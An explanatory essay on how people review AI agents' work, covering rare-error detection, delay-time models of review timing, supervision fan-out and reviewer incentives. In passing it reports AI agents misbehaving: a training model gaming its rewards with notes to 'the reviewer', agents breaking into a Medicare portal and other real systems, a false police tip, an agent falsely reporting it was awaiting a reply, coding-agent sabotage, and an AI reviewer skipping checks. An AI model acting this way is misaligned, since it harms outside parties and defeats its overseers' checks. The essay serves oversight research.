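The voting rule is more of a problem than the number of reviewers. If any one of the three could block a change, they would catch 84% of errors instead of 46%, and false alarms would rise from about 2% of correct changes to 5%. Those figures assume that the reviewers miss different errors, but three developers who all forget about refunds will probably approve the same faulty billing function. *Errors in visual search* found that people miss clearly visible targets almost at random but miss faint ones more consistently, which suggests that a second look would often help with the clearly visible ones.

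Epping and colleagues also ran a field experiment with 290 users of DiagnosUs, an app where people compete for prizes by labelling medical images. Blasts made up 20% of the images that needed labels. The app mixed in other images and revealed the right answer after each of those. Either 20% or 50% of these feedback images were blasts.

When blasts made up 20% of the feedback set, individuals missed roughly 35 to 40% of the blasts. Combining nine yes-or-no answers cut the miss rate to 28%, because individuals were right more often than not. When blasts made up 50% of the feedback set, people missed fewer blasts and raised more false alarms, although the images that needed labels were no different.

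Some participants estimated the probability of a blast instead of answering yes or no. Their pooled estimates were too low even after a correction for each person's bias. About three quarters of the images with a pooled estimate between 29% and 43% were blasts, and a 50% cut-off would have missed them. Epping and colleagues used the images with known answers to adjust the pooled estimates upward, which reduced misses to about 9%, with false alarms at only about 3%. A software team could do the same only if it had a set of past changes whose errors it already knew.

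### From images to agent work

Nobody in these experiments reviewed an agent's work, and the tasks differ from code review in ways that could make the effect larger or smaller. People judge a single image of a blood cell in seconds, while a 300-line code change takes much longer to review. Even after reading every line, a code reviewer can always run another test, so stopping too soon may matter more for code than for images.

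The developer also rarely learns whether her decision was right. This may weaken the prevalence effect, because people who get feedback after each decision are repeatedly told that "nothing there" was correct. Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment on spotting road hazards in which the effect appeared only with feedback. As clear cases become rare, people who sort borderline cases without feedback can even shift the other way and start to include milder ones. A developer whose agent rarely makes serious mistakes might start objecting to variable names without becoming more likely to find the missing refunds.

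The developer doesn't know the agent's true error rate either, so her criterion depends on the errors she sees. In the complacency example, a developer who checked less saw an error rate of 2.8% when the true rate was 10%. An ideal observer with a $d'$ of 2 who believed the 2.8% would catch 22% of the errors in the changes she read, instead of the 46% she would catch if she knew the true rate. Checking less can therefore lead her to miss a larger share of the errors in the work she does check.

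A particular kind of error can be very rare even if errors in general are not. An agent might make some mistake in one change out of ten but leave out refunds in only one out of a thousand. In *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, Mitroff and Biggs (2013) analysed millions of searches in Airport Scanner, a phone game about screening luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players also had less practice with the rarest items, so expectation may not explain the whole gap.

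A less strict criterion would not help a reviewer who has tested the billing function only on purchases, because she would object more often to correct and faulty versions alike.

### When agents improve

In the ideal-observer example, cutting the agent's error rate from 10% to 1% removes 90% of its errors, but the number the reviewer misses falls by only 83%, from 54 to 9 per 1,000 changes. The share of errors missed rises from 54% to 90%. The approved work is still much safer, since the share of approved changes containing an error falls from 5.8% to about 0.9%.

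The number of missed errors can rise as an agent improves. If the agent's error rate falls from 50% to 30%, the number missed rises slightly, from 79 to 85. There are fewer errors to catch, but the reviewer misses a larger share of them because they require stronger evidence before flagging one.

A reviewer's detection probability, $r$, therefore depends partly on how often the agent is wrong. If a team measured $r$ when its agent was often wrong, the figure may no longer hold a year later. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* might likewise have fixed fewer silent defects if the agent had rarely been wrong, although the experiment did not vary how often the agent was wrong.

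Real reviewers probably take time to adjust. CREST's *detecting rare targets* reports that expectations build up slowly, and that long-term experience influences people more than recent cases or predictions. So a developer might stay suspicious for a while after her agent improves, or stay too trusting when she moves a reliable agent to an unfamiliar codebase where it makes ten times as many mistakes.

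### What helps

Many attempts to help people find rare targets have failed. In a 2007 follow-up, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including having people search in pairs and forcing them to answer more slowly. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that improved detection of rare targets was giving people bursts of searches in which targets were common and they received feedback. This also increased false alarms. Other researchers have since filmed people as they searched, or shown them which parts of the image they had not yet looked at, but neither reduced the effect of rarity on detection.

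Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether the extra targets have to come in a burst. In the study, 102 students searched for a T in 250 displays, 10% of which contained one. Some got a burst of 50 extra searches halfway through, half of them with a target. Others got 50 extra searches scattered throughout, all with a target. Both groups found more of the real targets than they did without the extra searches, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%.

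Later experiments in the same series suggest that the extra targets help by making targets seem more common, and that they only help people find targets that look like the added ones. Airport security already does something like this by projecting fake weapons into images of real bags, mainly to train and monitor screeners. A software team could plant errors in an agent's changes, but if every planted error is a missing refund, reviewers may get no better at noticing a reversed login check.

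According to the formula, giving misses worse consequences should also help. Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent found in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023) that rewarding people for finding rare targets reduced the effect. Kunar and colleagues reduced it by giving people false feedback that exaggerated how many cancers they had missed in breast X-rays. But the feedback made people too ready to report a cancer, and a team that misled its reviewers this way would also risk losing their trust.

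Another approach is to ask people to pick the item that looks most like the target, instead of asking whether a target is present. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment by Taylor and colleagues in which the prevalence effect disappeared with this change. The effect came back in another study when people then had to decide whether the item they had picked was a target.

This makes the method impractical for an airport, because staff cannot open every bag. It may be more practical for a developer, who could name the part of each change most likely to be wrong and then test it, so that her final decision depends less on her expectations. Nobody in these studies tried this with code.

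## The time between an error and its harm

A reviewer who misses the refund error on Monday can still catch it on Thursday if no bill has gone out by then. How much a miss matters therefore depends on how long the error stays harmless and how many more chances people have to find it. Maintenance engineers have a mathematical model of the same problem in machines.

Wang, in *Delay Time Modelling*, credits the idea of delay time to Christer, who introduced it in 1976 in work on maintaining buildings. A machine runs normally until it develops a defect that an inspector could find, and then keeps running with the defect until it fails. The delay time, $h$, is how long it runs with the defect. An inspection can prevent the failure only if it takes place after the defect appears and before the machine fails.

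The delay time depends on who is looking. Wang gives the example of a car whose exhaust collapses because a bracket has rusted through. Drivers don't normally look under the car, so for them the delay time is close to zero. A mechanic could have seen the rust weeks or months earlier. If loose bolts had caused the collapse, the driver might have felt the car vibrate for days or weeks beforehand.

The delay time for the error in the billing function also depends on how the developer tests it. If she tests it with a refund, she could find the error as soon as the agent has written the code, so the delay time runs from then until the first wrong bill goes out. If she tests it only on purchases, the delay time is zero, because nothing she does would reveal the error before a customer complains.

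### Inspecting a machine

The simplest version of the model for a complex machine makes these main assumptions:

1. Inspectors check the machine every $T$ days.
2. They find every defect that is present, raise no false alarms and repair what they find at once.
3. Defects arise at random, at a constant average rate of $\lambda$ per day.
4. A defect's delay time does not depend on when the defect arose.
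5. Everyone notices a failure as soon as it happens, and someone repairs it immediately.

Let $F(t)$ be the chance that a delay time is shorter than $t$ days. A defect that arises $u$ days after an inspection has $T-u$ days to go until the next one, so the chance that it causes a failure first is $F(T-u)$. Adding this up over all the moments at which a defect could arise gives the expected number of failures between two inspections:

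$$E[N] = \lambda \int_0^T F(T-u)\,du = \lambda \int_0^T F(t)\,dt$$

According to Wang, case studies have rarely supported the assumption that inspectors find every defect. A more realistic assumption is that each inspection has a probability $r$ of finding a defect that is present. Missed defects remain in the next interval, where they can cause a failure or be inspected again.

### Applying the model to an agent's work

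Christer and Wang wrote about machines, and applying their model to AI agents is an analogy, not a published result. A latent error takes the place of the defect, a review takes the place of the inspection, and harm takes the place of the failure. People prevent the harm only if

$$\text{detection delay} < \text{delay time}$$

where the detection delay is the time from when the error enters the work to when someone discovers it. (For an error that someone could find straight away, both times start at the same moment.) The condition for a safe takeover has the same form, with takeover time on the left and the time budget on the right. If the correction takes a day, the developer has to find the error at least a day before it does harm, much as a driver needs a buffer in which to brake.

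A driver spends nearly all of the takeover time responding, whereas most of a detection delay may pass before anyone checks the work. The developer may need only ten minutes to read the billing function, but she might not open the file until three days after the error was made. If she misses the error then, the next chance to catch it is at the next review.

Some of the assumptions fit delegated work badly. An agent that has misunderstood how refunds work may repeat the mistake in ten files in one night, so errors can come in clusters. Clustering makes some weeks much worse than others but does not change the average number of harmful errors.

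A fixed deadline is more of a problem because the delay time then depends on when the agent made the error. If all bills go out on the last day of the month, an error made on the 1st stays harmless for about four weeks, and one made on the 29th for a day or two. A review just before the billing run would cover the whole month's errors, while a review on the 15th would miss any made later.

People also don't always correct the errors they find. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes automated monitors that flagged faulty training environments, the simulated tasks on which an AI model practises. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, so the faulty environments stayed in use longer. $r$ therefore has to be the chance that a review leads to a correction.

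### A worked example

Suppose an agent makes an average of one latent error a day in a billing system, and the delay between each error and its harm follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 days. The probability that an error does harm within $t$ days is then $F(t) = 1 - e^{-t/10}$, so about half of the errors do harm within a week and 37% stay harmless for more than 10 days. With this distribution, an error that has been harmless for three weeks is no more likely to do harm tomorrow than one the agent made today.

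If a perfect reviewer checks all the work once a week, the expected number of errors that do harm each week is

$$7 - 10\left(1 - e^{-0.7}\right) \approx 2.0$$

So about two of the week's seven errors do harm before she looks. If she checks daily, only about one error every three weeks does. The share of errors that are still harmless at their first review is

$$s = \frac{1 - e^{-T/10}}{T/10}$$

which is 95% with daily review and 72% with weekly review.

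Now suppose $r$ is 0.4, close to the detection rate for silent defects in *Looks Fine to Me*. At the first review she catches a share $sr$ of the errors. Of those she misses, a share $e^{-T/10}$ are still harmless at the next review, where she again has a 40% chance of catching each one. Continuing in this way gives the share she catches before they do harm:

$$sr + s(1-r)e^{-T/10}\,r + s(1-r)^2e^{-2T/10}\,r + \dots = \frac{sr}{1-(1-r)e^{-T/10}}$$

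| Share of errors caught before harm | Daily review | Weekly review |
|---|---|---|
| $r = 0.4$, she returns to the work at every review | 83% | 41% |
| $r = 0.4$, she reviews each piece of work once | 38% | 29% |
| $r = 0.8$, she returns to the work at every review | 93% | 64% |
| $r = 0.8$, she reviews each piece of work once | 76% | 58% |

Daily review does well in the top row because an error that stays harmless for ten days gets about ten reviews. But a developer who approves a change may never open it again. With only one review, checking sooner cannot raise the share above $r$, because even an immediate review misses 60% of the errors. Going from weekly to daily review raises the share from 29% to 38%, whereas doubling $r$ and keeping weekly review raises it to 58%.

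The results also depend on how much the delay varies. Wang mentions a similar concept in reliability engineering, the potential failure interval, which treats the delay as constant. If every error did harm after exactly ten days, repeated reviews with $r = 0.4$ would catch 99% of errors with daily review and 50% with weekly review, instead of 83% and 41%. Errors that do harm quickly are the hardest to catch in time, so a team that plans around the average delay will overestimate how many errors it will catch in time.

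### Harm that nobody notices

Some harm is not obvious when it happens. A fire extinguisher that has lost its pressure may look normal until someone tests it or needs it. Cavalcante, Scarf and Berrade (2019), in *Imperfect inspection of a system with unrevealed failure*, modelled such emergency equipment, for example a valve that isolates a damaged section of a pipeline. In their model, a failed valve adds to the cost for as long as it stays in place, because it would not work in an emergency.

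Similarly, a review can't prevent all of the harm from code that leaks customers' addresses, and how much harm the leak does depends on the detection delay. On average, an error arises halfway between two reviews, so it waits $T/2$ for the first one. If each review has a probability $r$ of finding it, people need $1/r$ reviews on average. That is $1/r - 1$ reviews after the first, each of which adds $T$:

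$$\text{mean detection delay} = \frac{T}{2} + T\left(\frac{1}{r} - 1\right) = T\left(\frac{1}{r} - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

With $r = 0.4$ this is $2T$, or two days with daily review and two weeks with weekly review. Of the two weeks, three and a half days pass before the first review, and ten and a half pass after it because reviews miss the leak. A developer who read the code twice as fast would find the leak only a few minutes sooner.

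Halving the interval between reviews cuts the average from 14 days to 7, and doubling $r$ cuts it to just over 5. Some leaks last much longer than the average, and about 8% would still be undiscovered after five weekly reviews.

### Missing the same error every time

The 83% and the two-week average are correct only if a reviewer who missed an error last week has the same 40% chance of catching it this week. Her chance is probably lower, because whatever made her miss it the first time may not have changed.

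Suppose she knows how to test for 40% of the errors and always catches those, but never catches the rest. She still finds 40% of the errors present at a first review, but later reviews of the same work find no more. With daily review she catches 38% of errors before they do harm, and with weekly review 29%, the same as if she had reviewed everything once. She never discovers the 60% she can't test for, so the mean detection delay is infinite.

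In a milder case, each review has a 70% chance of detecting half of the errors and a 10% chance of detecting the other half, so the average is still 40%. She then catches 71% of errors before harm with daily review and 36% with weekly review. With weekly review, the mean detection delay for hidden harm rises from two weeks to more than five. A gap this large in detection rates is realistic, since success rates in *Looks Fine to Me* differed even more between the refund task and the merged-classes task.

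Later inspections of a machine may be more likely to find a fault. Cavalcante and colleagues let the chance of a miss depend on the state of the equipment, because an inspector is more likely to miss a small leak in a valve than a large one. They compare this to medical screening, which misses fewer cases as a disease develops. But a line of code that ignores refunds doesn't deteriorate, so the developer will find it no easier to spot on the tenth reading than on the first, unless a draft bill for a returned coat has appeared in the meantime.

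A test can also miss the same fault every time because it doesn't reproduce the conditions that expose it. Cavalcante and colleagues give the example of the Fukushima nuclear plant. Its operators would have tested the emergency power systems regularly and found them working, but none could supply power when the flood came. More frequent tests of the same kind would probably have kept passing, as a billing test that contains only purchases would.

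A search of AI records had a similar gap. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that the company searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems. The search had missed one set of records, which contained a fourth case, from January. Staff noticed the omission only in August, while collecting material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Repeating the same search would probably have missed the case again.

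Anthropic then searched about 481 million records in two stages. A first scan picked out 9.2 million records with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the four known cases again and no others as serious. It is more reassuring than a repeat of the original search would have been, because it covered different records and used a different method. For the same reason, the developer would probably gain more from having a colleague test a returned item than from rereading her own billing function.

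Maintenance engineers can also replace a part at a fixed age, regardless of inspection results. Cavalcante and colleagues found that this partly makes up for poor inspections. It works because a new valve is usually sound. A team could have an agent rewrite the billing function every year, but if the instructions still don't mention refunds, the new version may have the same error.

### Errors that later work reuses

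An error can become harder to fix the longer it remains, because other work comes to depend on it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. They had Claude read the full record of each run and identify where the error entered, where it spread and when the failure appeared.

The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the error and the visible failure was 67% of the run's length. In a 100-step run, a typical error might occur at step 18 and become apparent around step 85, so the agents could have spent the steps in between building on it.

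An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and reported for the next 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Checking who received the message would probably have revealed the mistake immediately.

In 72% of the runs, agents had a chance to catch the error because something in the record contradicted it before the failure. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on the evidence. Something flagged a problem in 31% of all the runs, but no response removed the error. These figures probably understate how well agents correct themselves, because the sample contains only failures and so excludes runs in which an agent noticed its mistake and recovered. A single AI model also made all the annotations, with high confidence in only 38 of the 95.

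Suppose agents copy the faulty billing calculation into two new places a day, such as payment reminders and tax reports. If the developer finds the error after two days, she has five places to correct, including the original. After two weeks, she has 29. If the other programs all called one shared function, she could correct the calculation once, but she would still have to repair any wrong totals they had stored.

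Reuse also makes the first harm come sooner. If the same error is in five places, and each has an independent delay time with a mean of 10 days, the first harm comes after two days on average. More copies give people more chances to notice the error, but someone who doesn't think of refunds may well miss it in all five places.

### What people can still undo

Harm matters less if people can reverse it, so the delay time can also end when an error is no longer easy to undo. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that a model in training had learned to game its rewards. For example, it wrote notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The company went back to a copy saved before the model had learned this, and lost three days of training. If staff had noticed a month later, going back to the same copy would have lost another month of training.

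Backups help only if a clean one still exists when someone finds the error. Suppose a team reviews its customer database every week with $r = 0.4$ and keeps each backup for seven days. An error gets one review before the last clean backup is deleted, so 60% of errors are still undetected by then. If the team keeps backups for four weeks, an error gets four reviews and only 13% are still undetected. Keeping backups longer requires no extra reviewing, but the 13% figure again assumes that repeated misses are independent.

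Restoring a saved copy of the agent often isn't enough. Wang and colleagues judge that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have sufficed in 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. Restoring the agent also doesn't undo its effects on other systems, such as the renamed chat account. It can even repeat them, since some existing tools let a restored agent reissue payments it had already made. If a developer restores her agent to a point before it sent the bills, it might send them all again.

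The team can also lengthen the delay time. If it holds each change for seven days before the change takes effect, every error gets at least one weekly review before it can do harm. With $r = 0.4$ and repeated reviews, the share of errors caught in time rises from 41% to 65%. But the hold also delays useful changes by a week, including corrections to earlier errors.

### Two incidents in 2026

Two incidents show how long detection can take when an agent acts harmfully during a company's internal tests. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

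On 18 July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 used a form on a Philadelphia police website to claim that it might have information about an unsolved murder. It had been inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) adds that Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms in general.

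| | Medicare portal | False police tip |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acts | 19 June | 18 July |
| The company finds out | By 12 August, up to 54 days later | 28 September, 72 days later |
| The company tells the agency | 10 September, 29 days after that | 7 October, 9 days after that |
| Total | 83 days | 81 days |

Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) gives the date on which Anthropic found the tip in its test logs. That date divides the 81 days into the 72 before Anthropic knew of the tip and the nine it then took to tell the police. More frequent or more thorough reviews could have shortened only the first delay. In the Medicare case, more than a third of the total delay came after OpenAI had documented the breach. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI admits that it should have handled its response better.

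OpenAI's warning then also had to wait for a review. The company emailed it to an address for reporting security problems at 2.42 on a Thursday morning. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, saw it on Friday afternoon during a "daily sweep" of the inbox. Information Age reported a gap of almost 36 hours. Sweeps every 24 hours that missed nothing would have found the email sooner, so either Thursday's sweep missed it or the sweeps were not evenly spaced.

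The agent took the Medicare data within about an hour, so no review in the following weeks could have prevented the loss. An earlier review could still have limited further harm. Services Australia confirmed on 15 September that the security flaw existed, so other attackers could probably have used it throughout the summer.

The police tip could have done harm within hours if an investigator had read it the next morning. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. The tip had little impact because the police website's system marked it as spam and never forwarded it, not because anyone found the error in time. The police still called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

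When an agent can do harm this quickly, a check has to come before the action. After earlier incidents, Anthropic built a classifier that monitors for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks them before they run and alerts a person. It might not have stopped the police tip, since that test allowed the agent to visit real websites. A check that blocks actions also reviews each one only once, with no wait, so in the model it prevents a share $r$ of the harmful actions.

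## How often to check and how much to read

Daily reviews catch more errors in time than weekly ones, but they take up more of the reviewer's week. Engineers studied a similar trade-off in the 1950s and 1960s, when pilots and plant operators had more dials than they could watch at once.

### Looking at dials

*An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers* (Senders, Elkind and colleagues, 1966) treated each look at a dial as one sample of a changing signal. According to the sampling theorem of communications engineering, about two samples per cycle of the fastest fluctuation are enough to follow a signal. A pressure dial that takes at least a minute to swing up and back therefore needs a look every 30 seconds, while an airspeed dial that can do so in ten seconds needs one every five seconds.

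The experiment strongly supported the simple theory that people look at a dial about as often as its signal requires. Senders and colleagues also proposed that the last reading affects when a person looks next. For example, an operator might return sooner to a dial that was close to its limit.

Sheridan (1970), in *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample*, added costs and benefits. His method finds the checking interval with the highest expected payoff for a supervisor who resets the controls after each look. Before looking, she considers each reading she might get, how likely it is, and how much she would gain by responding to it. Waiting longer saves the cost of looking, but leaves the controls set for conditions that may have changed.

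A much simpler calculation, with made-up numbers, applies the idea to an agent. Let a review cost $k$ minutes, let errors arise at a rate of $\lambda$ per day, and let each error cost $h$ minutes for every day it remains. If each review finds every error, the average error waits half an interval, and the best interval is

$$T^* = \sqrt{\frac{2k}{\lambda h}}$$

If a review takes an hour, an error arises every ten days and each one wastes 30 minutes of the developer's day until it is found, the best interval between reviews is 6.3 days. If each review finds only 40% of the errors present, errors go undetected for an average of two intervals instead of half an interval, and the best interval falls to 3.2 days. Reviews and errors together then take up 38 minutes of her day instead of 19.

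People sometimes check too often, which is the opposite of complacency. In an experiment in *Supervisory sampling and control* (Sheridan and Rouse, 1972), people predicted a randomly varying signal and decided when to sample it. They were penalized for each sample and for inaccurate predictions. They tended to avoid long intervals between samples even when a long interval was best, possibly because each look gave them an answer. A developer might likewise glance at an agent's progress too often and test its finished code too rarely, though the experiment did not include a choice between different kinds of checks.

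Latent errors fit these models badly. The developer can read a dial's current value at a glance, but she can't tell that way whether the billing function is correct. She also has no visible signal to time her checks by, because the agent leaves out refunds once and nothing visible changes afterward. If she decides when to look next based on her last check, she will wait a long time, because everything seemed fine.

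### How many agents one person can supervise

Research on robots offers a way to estimate how many machines one person can supervise, known as the fan-out. The computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed in 2003 that

$$\text{fan-out} \approx 1 + \frac{\text{neglect time}}{\text{interaction time}}$$

Neglect time is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to get it working well again.

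If a coding agent works for 40 minutes before it stops, and the developer needs ten minutes to check the result and give it a new task, her fan-out is 1 + 40/10, or five agents. She can spend ten minutes on each in turn, and the first will stop just as she finishes with the fifth.

But the agent's performance may have become unacceptable long before it stopped. If it starts emailing wrong bills ten minutes into the run, the neglect time is ten minutes and the fan-out is only two. A developer with five agents would return 30 minutes after the first wrong bill. At five bills a second, all 2,000 would have gone out within seven minutes of the first.

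Measuring neglect time only until the agent stops can also underestimate it. An agent that finishes the billing function in 45 seconds can sit idle until the developer is free, and an error in the function will do no harm until the bills go out. This gives her more choice about when to review, but she still has the same amount to review. If her agents produce ten functions a day and each takes ten minutes to review, she has 100 minutes of reviewing a day.

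The formula also makes careless supervision look efficient. A developer who spends two minutes approving each result and assigning the next task appears able to run 21 agents. If she spends 20 minutes testing each result, she can run three.

Running three agents at once is also common in practice. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers and researchers at Microsoft who regularly run agents in parallel, and eight of them usually ran three. The team then gave 16 developers a planning tool, a log and a dashboard that showed which agents needed attention. With these tools, participants completed 63% more tickets (small work assignments) per unit of time in short coding tasks and supervised one more agent at peak. They did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting agents. The tools apparently made it easier to keep track of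 agents but not to verify the agents' work.

### More output than people can read

Agents can produce more than people have time to read. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's study of its own staff, reports that by August 2026, agents in interactive sessions worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) explains that the calculation leaves out waits of more than 30 minutes and assumes a 40-hour week, so the ratio may include shorter waits and would be lower if employees worked longer hours.

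A study estimates that non-technical employees would need half of their working week to read everything their agents produce, assuming a reading speed of 250 words a minute. Hochstein (2026) lists the study's estimates by department in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*.

| Department | Hours needed to read one week's output |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
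| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

An engineer would have to read about 6.4 million words a week to check all the output. If she read for 40 hours and did nothing else, she would get through about 9% of it. If errors were spread evenly through the output and she had a 0.4 probability of detecting each one in the part she read, she would catch less than 4% of all errors.

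The share of the important output that a person can read may be higher, because an agent's output probably includes a lot of working notes and code that it later replaces, and the final change is much shorter. But 250 words a minute is a speed for reading prose, and someone who also has to think of a test and run it will get through far less.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that the study also found agents spent 80% of the time in Claude sessions waiting for a person. For example, an agent might work for one minute and then wait four for a reply. Hochstein points out that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. Employees could cut the waiting sharply by approving everything immediately, but their oversight would be worse.

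Employees have responded with what the study calls "meta-work", such as building an agent that sorts other agents' requests or having one agent review another's output. Meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of interactive Claude sessions, but these figures do not measure how much of their working time employees spend managing agents.

All of these figures come from one company, which also makes the agents. One employee described constant pressure to use Claude for everything, so other companies may have much less output to read.

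### When a check is worth the time

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, compares the cost of checking with the cost of missing an error. In one example, checking all nine figures in a financial brief takes 27 minutes, and a wrong figure that reaches the client costs ten hours, or 600 minutes. A full check pays if the share of briefs with an error is above

$$\frac{27}{600} = 4.5\%$$

This assumes that a full check finds every error. If it found only 40% of them, the break-even rate would rise to 11.25%, because the same 27 minutes would prevent less harm. In the earlier calculation, a lower detection rate was a reason to review more often because errors stayed in the work until a later review found them, but here each brief gets only one check.

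A reviewer can also check part of the work. In another example, Lijo assumes that a reviewer takes five minutes on average to find an error if there is one, that repairing it takes ten minutes, and that an escaped error again costs ten hours. The chance of finding an error within $V$ minutes is $1 - e^{-V/5}$, so the first minute has an 18% chance of success and each later minute adds less. The best time to spend is

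$$V^* = 5 \ln\left(\frac{q}{q^\dagger}\right), \qquad q^\dagger = \frac{5}{600-10} \approx 0.85\%$$

where $q$ is the agent's error rate. Below 0.85%, checking is not worth even one minute. This threshold is much lower than 4.5% because the reviewer can do a quick check instead of a full one.

The reviewer should spend about 12 minutes on each piece of work if the agent is wrong 10% of the time, and 50 seconds if it is wrong 1% of the time. In both cases, 0.85% of the finished work contains an error. A better agent saves her time but does not make the finished work more accurate until its error rate falls below the threshold.

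These results assume that checking for longer always gives her another chance to find the error, which is not true if she never thinks of the right test. They also assume that she knows the error rate. If it is 10% and she believes it is 1%, she saves about 11.5 minutes of checking per task, but ten times as many errors escape. After counting the harm from those errors and the repairs she no longer makes, she loses 33.5 minutes per task. If she instead overestimated the error rate tenfold, she would lose only about seven minutes. When she is unsure how reliable an agent is, she therefore loses less time by being too suspicious than by being too trusting.

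Lijo tested some of these predictions on AI reviewers rather than people. A Claude model checked financial briefs written by another Claude model, and was told the costs of checking and of missing an error. When the stated error rate was 2%, the reviewer checked nothing in three quarters of its reviews. At 5%, it checked every figure in 54% of reviews, and at 10% and above it checked every figure in all of them.

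In another part of the experiment, 30% of the briefs contained an error, but the model reviewing them was told the rate was 3%. It checked nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure, compared with none when it was told the true rate. Telling the model to treat the stated rate as unverified did not help. In 26 of 40 reviews, it called the rate unverified and then checked nothing. This matters for teams that have agents review other agents' work, but people may respond differently.

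Before a team stops checking, it needs evidence that the error rate is low enough. Lijo calculates that if a team checks about 67 randomly chosen pieces of work and finds them all correct, it can be 95% confident that the rate is below 4.5%. Showing that the rate is below 0.85% would take 352 pieces. If each check finds only 40% of errors, the team would need about 165 pieces instead of 67, and no number of checks would be enough for errors that the checks can never find.

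### Paying people to check carefully

A check can be worthwhile for a company but not for the person who does it. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, research by Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon concludes that motivating people to check an AI gets more expensive as the AI becomes more reliable.

Suppose a company cannot see how carefully a reviewer works, so it pays her a bonus whenever the finished work is correct. Checking finds every error but takes effort she values at $10. If the agent is wrong 10% of the time, she gets the bonus 90% of the time without checking and every time if she checks. The bonus has to be at least $100 for the extra 10% chance of getting it to be worth her effort. If the agent is wrong 1% of the time, the bonus has to be at least $1,000.

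If an undetected error costs the company $5,000 and the error rate is 1%, checking saves the company an average of $50 per task. That is well above the $10 of effort but far below the $1,000 bonus, so the company would do better to accept the errors. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, some companies may rationally prefer a less reliable AI because it keeps people more engaged.

Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. If pay depends only on whether the finished work is correct, the pay needed to keep reviewers working grows without limit as the AI's errors become rarer. Random spot checks do not avoid this. If the company in the example verified one task in ten and paid the bonus only on those tasks, the bonus would have to be $10,000.

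Their solution is to plant errors and pay reviewers for catching them. If 5% of the tasks contain a planted error, a $200 bonus for each one caught makes checking worth $10 per task, however rarely the agent makes real mistakes. Reviewers must not be able to tell planted errors from real ones, or they will look only for the planted ones.

The proofs assume that reviewers care only about pay and effort, and that pay can never be negative. A company that could fine a reviewer $1,000 for each missed error would create the same incentive at little cost, though few employees would accept such a contract. Developers may also check carefully because they take pride in their work or will have to fix the errors themselves. These motives probably make the problem less severe than the proofs suggest, but they don't increase the time available for review.

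### Choosing what to review

In this made-up example, a developer has 200 minutes a week to review 100 changes, ten of which contain an error. A careful review of one change takes ten minutes and catches 70% of errors. The table compares four ways to spend the time.

| Rule | How she spends 200 minutes | Errors caught or prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Review everything | Two minutes on each of the 100 changes | 2.1 |
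| Random sample | Ten minutes on each of 20 changes | 1.4 |
| Risk-based selection | Ten minutes on each of the 20 riskiest changes, which contain six of the errors | 4.2 |
| Agent-initiated questions | Five minutes on each of 40 questions, three of which prevent an error | 3 |

Reviewing everything beats the random sample here only because the first row uses Lijo's assumption that the first minutes find the most. Under that assumption, a reviewer who looks for two minutes has a 21% chance of catching an error. If finding an error means setting up a test that takes eight minutes, that reviewer finds nothing. A rule that people must review everything can also hide how little they examine. Long and colleagues cite an experiment in which 94% of more than 100 developers failed to detect sabotage by a coding agent, most often because they had barely reviewed the code.

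Risk-based selection does best if the developer can predict where the errors are. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative similarly says that oversight takes less effort when an AI's strengths and weaknesses across tasks are predictable. But if the 20 changes she selects contain only one error, she will catch 0.7 errors on average, half as many as with a random sample.

The likelihood of an error is only part of the risk. A reasonable way to rank changes is by how much harm each minute of review would prevent:

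$$\frac{\text{chance of an error} \times r \times \text{cost if it escapes}}{\text{review time}}$$

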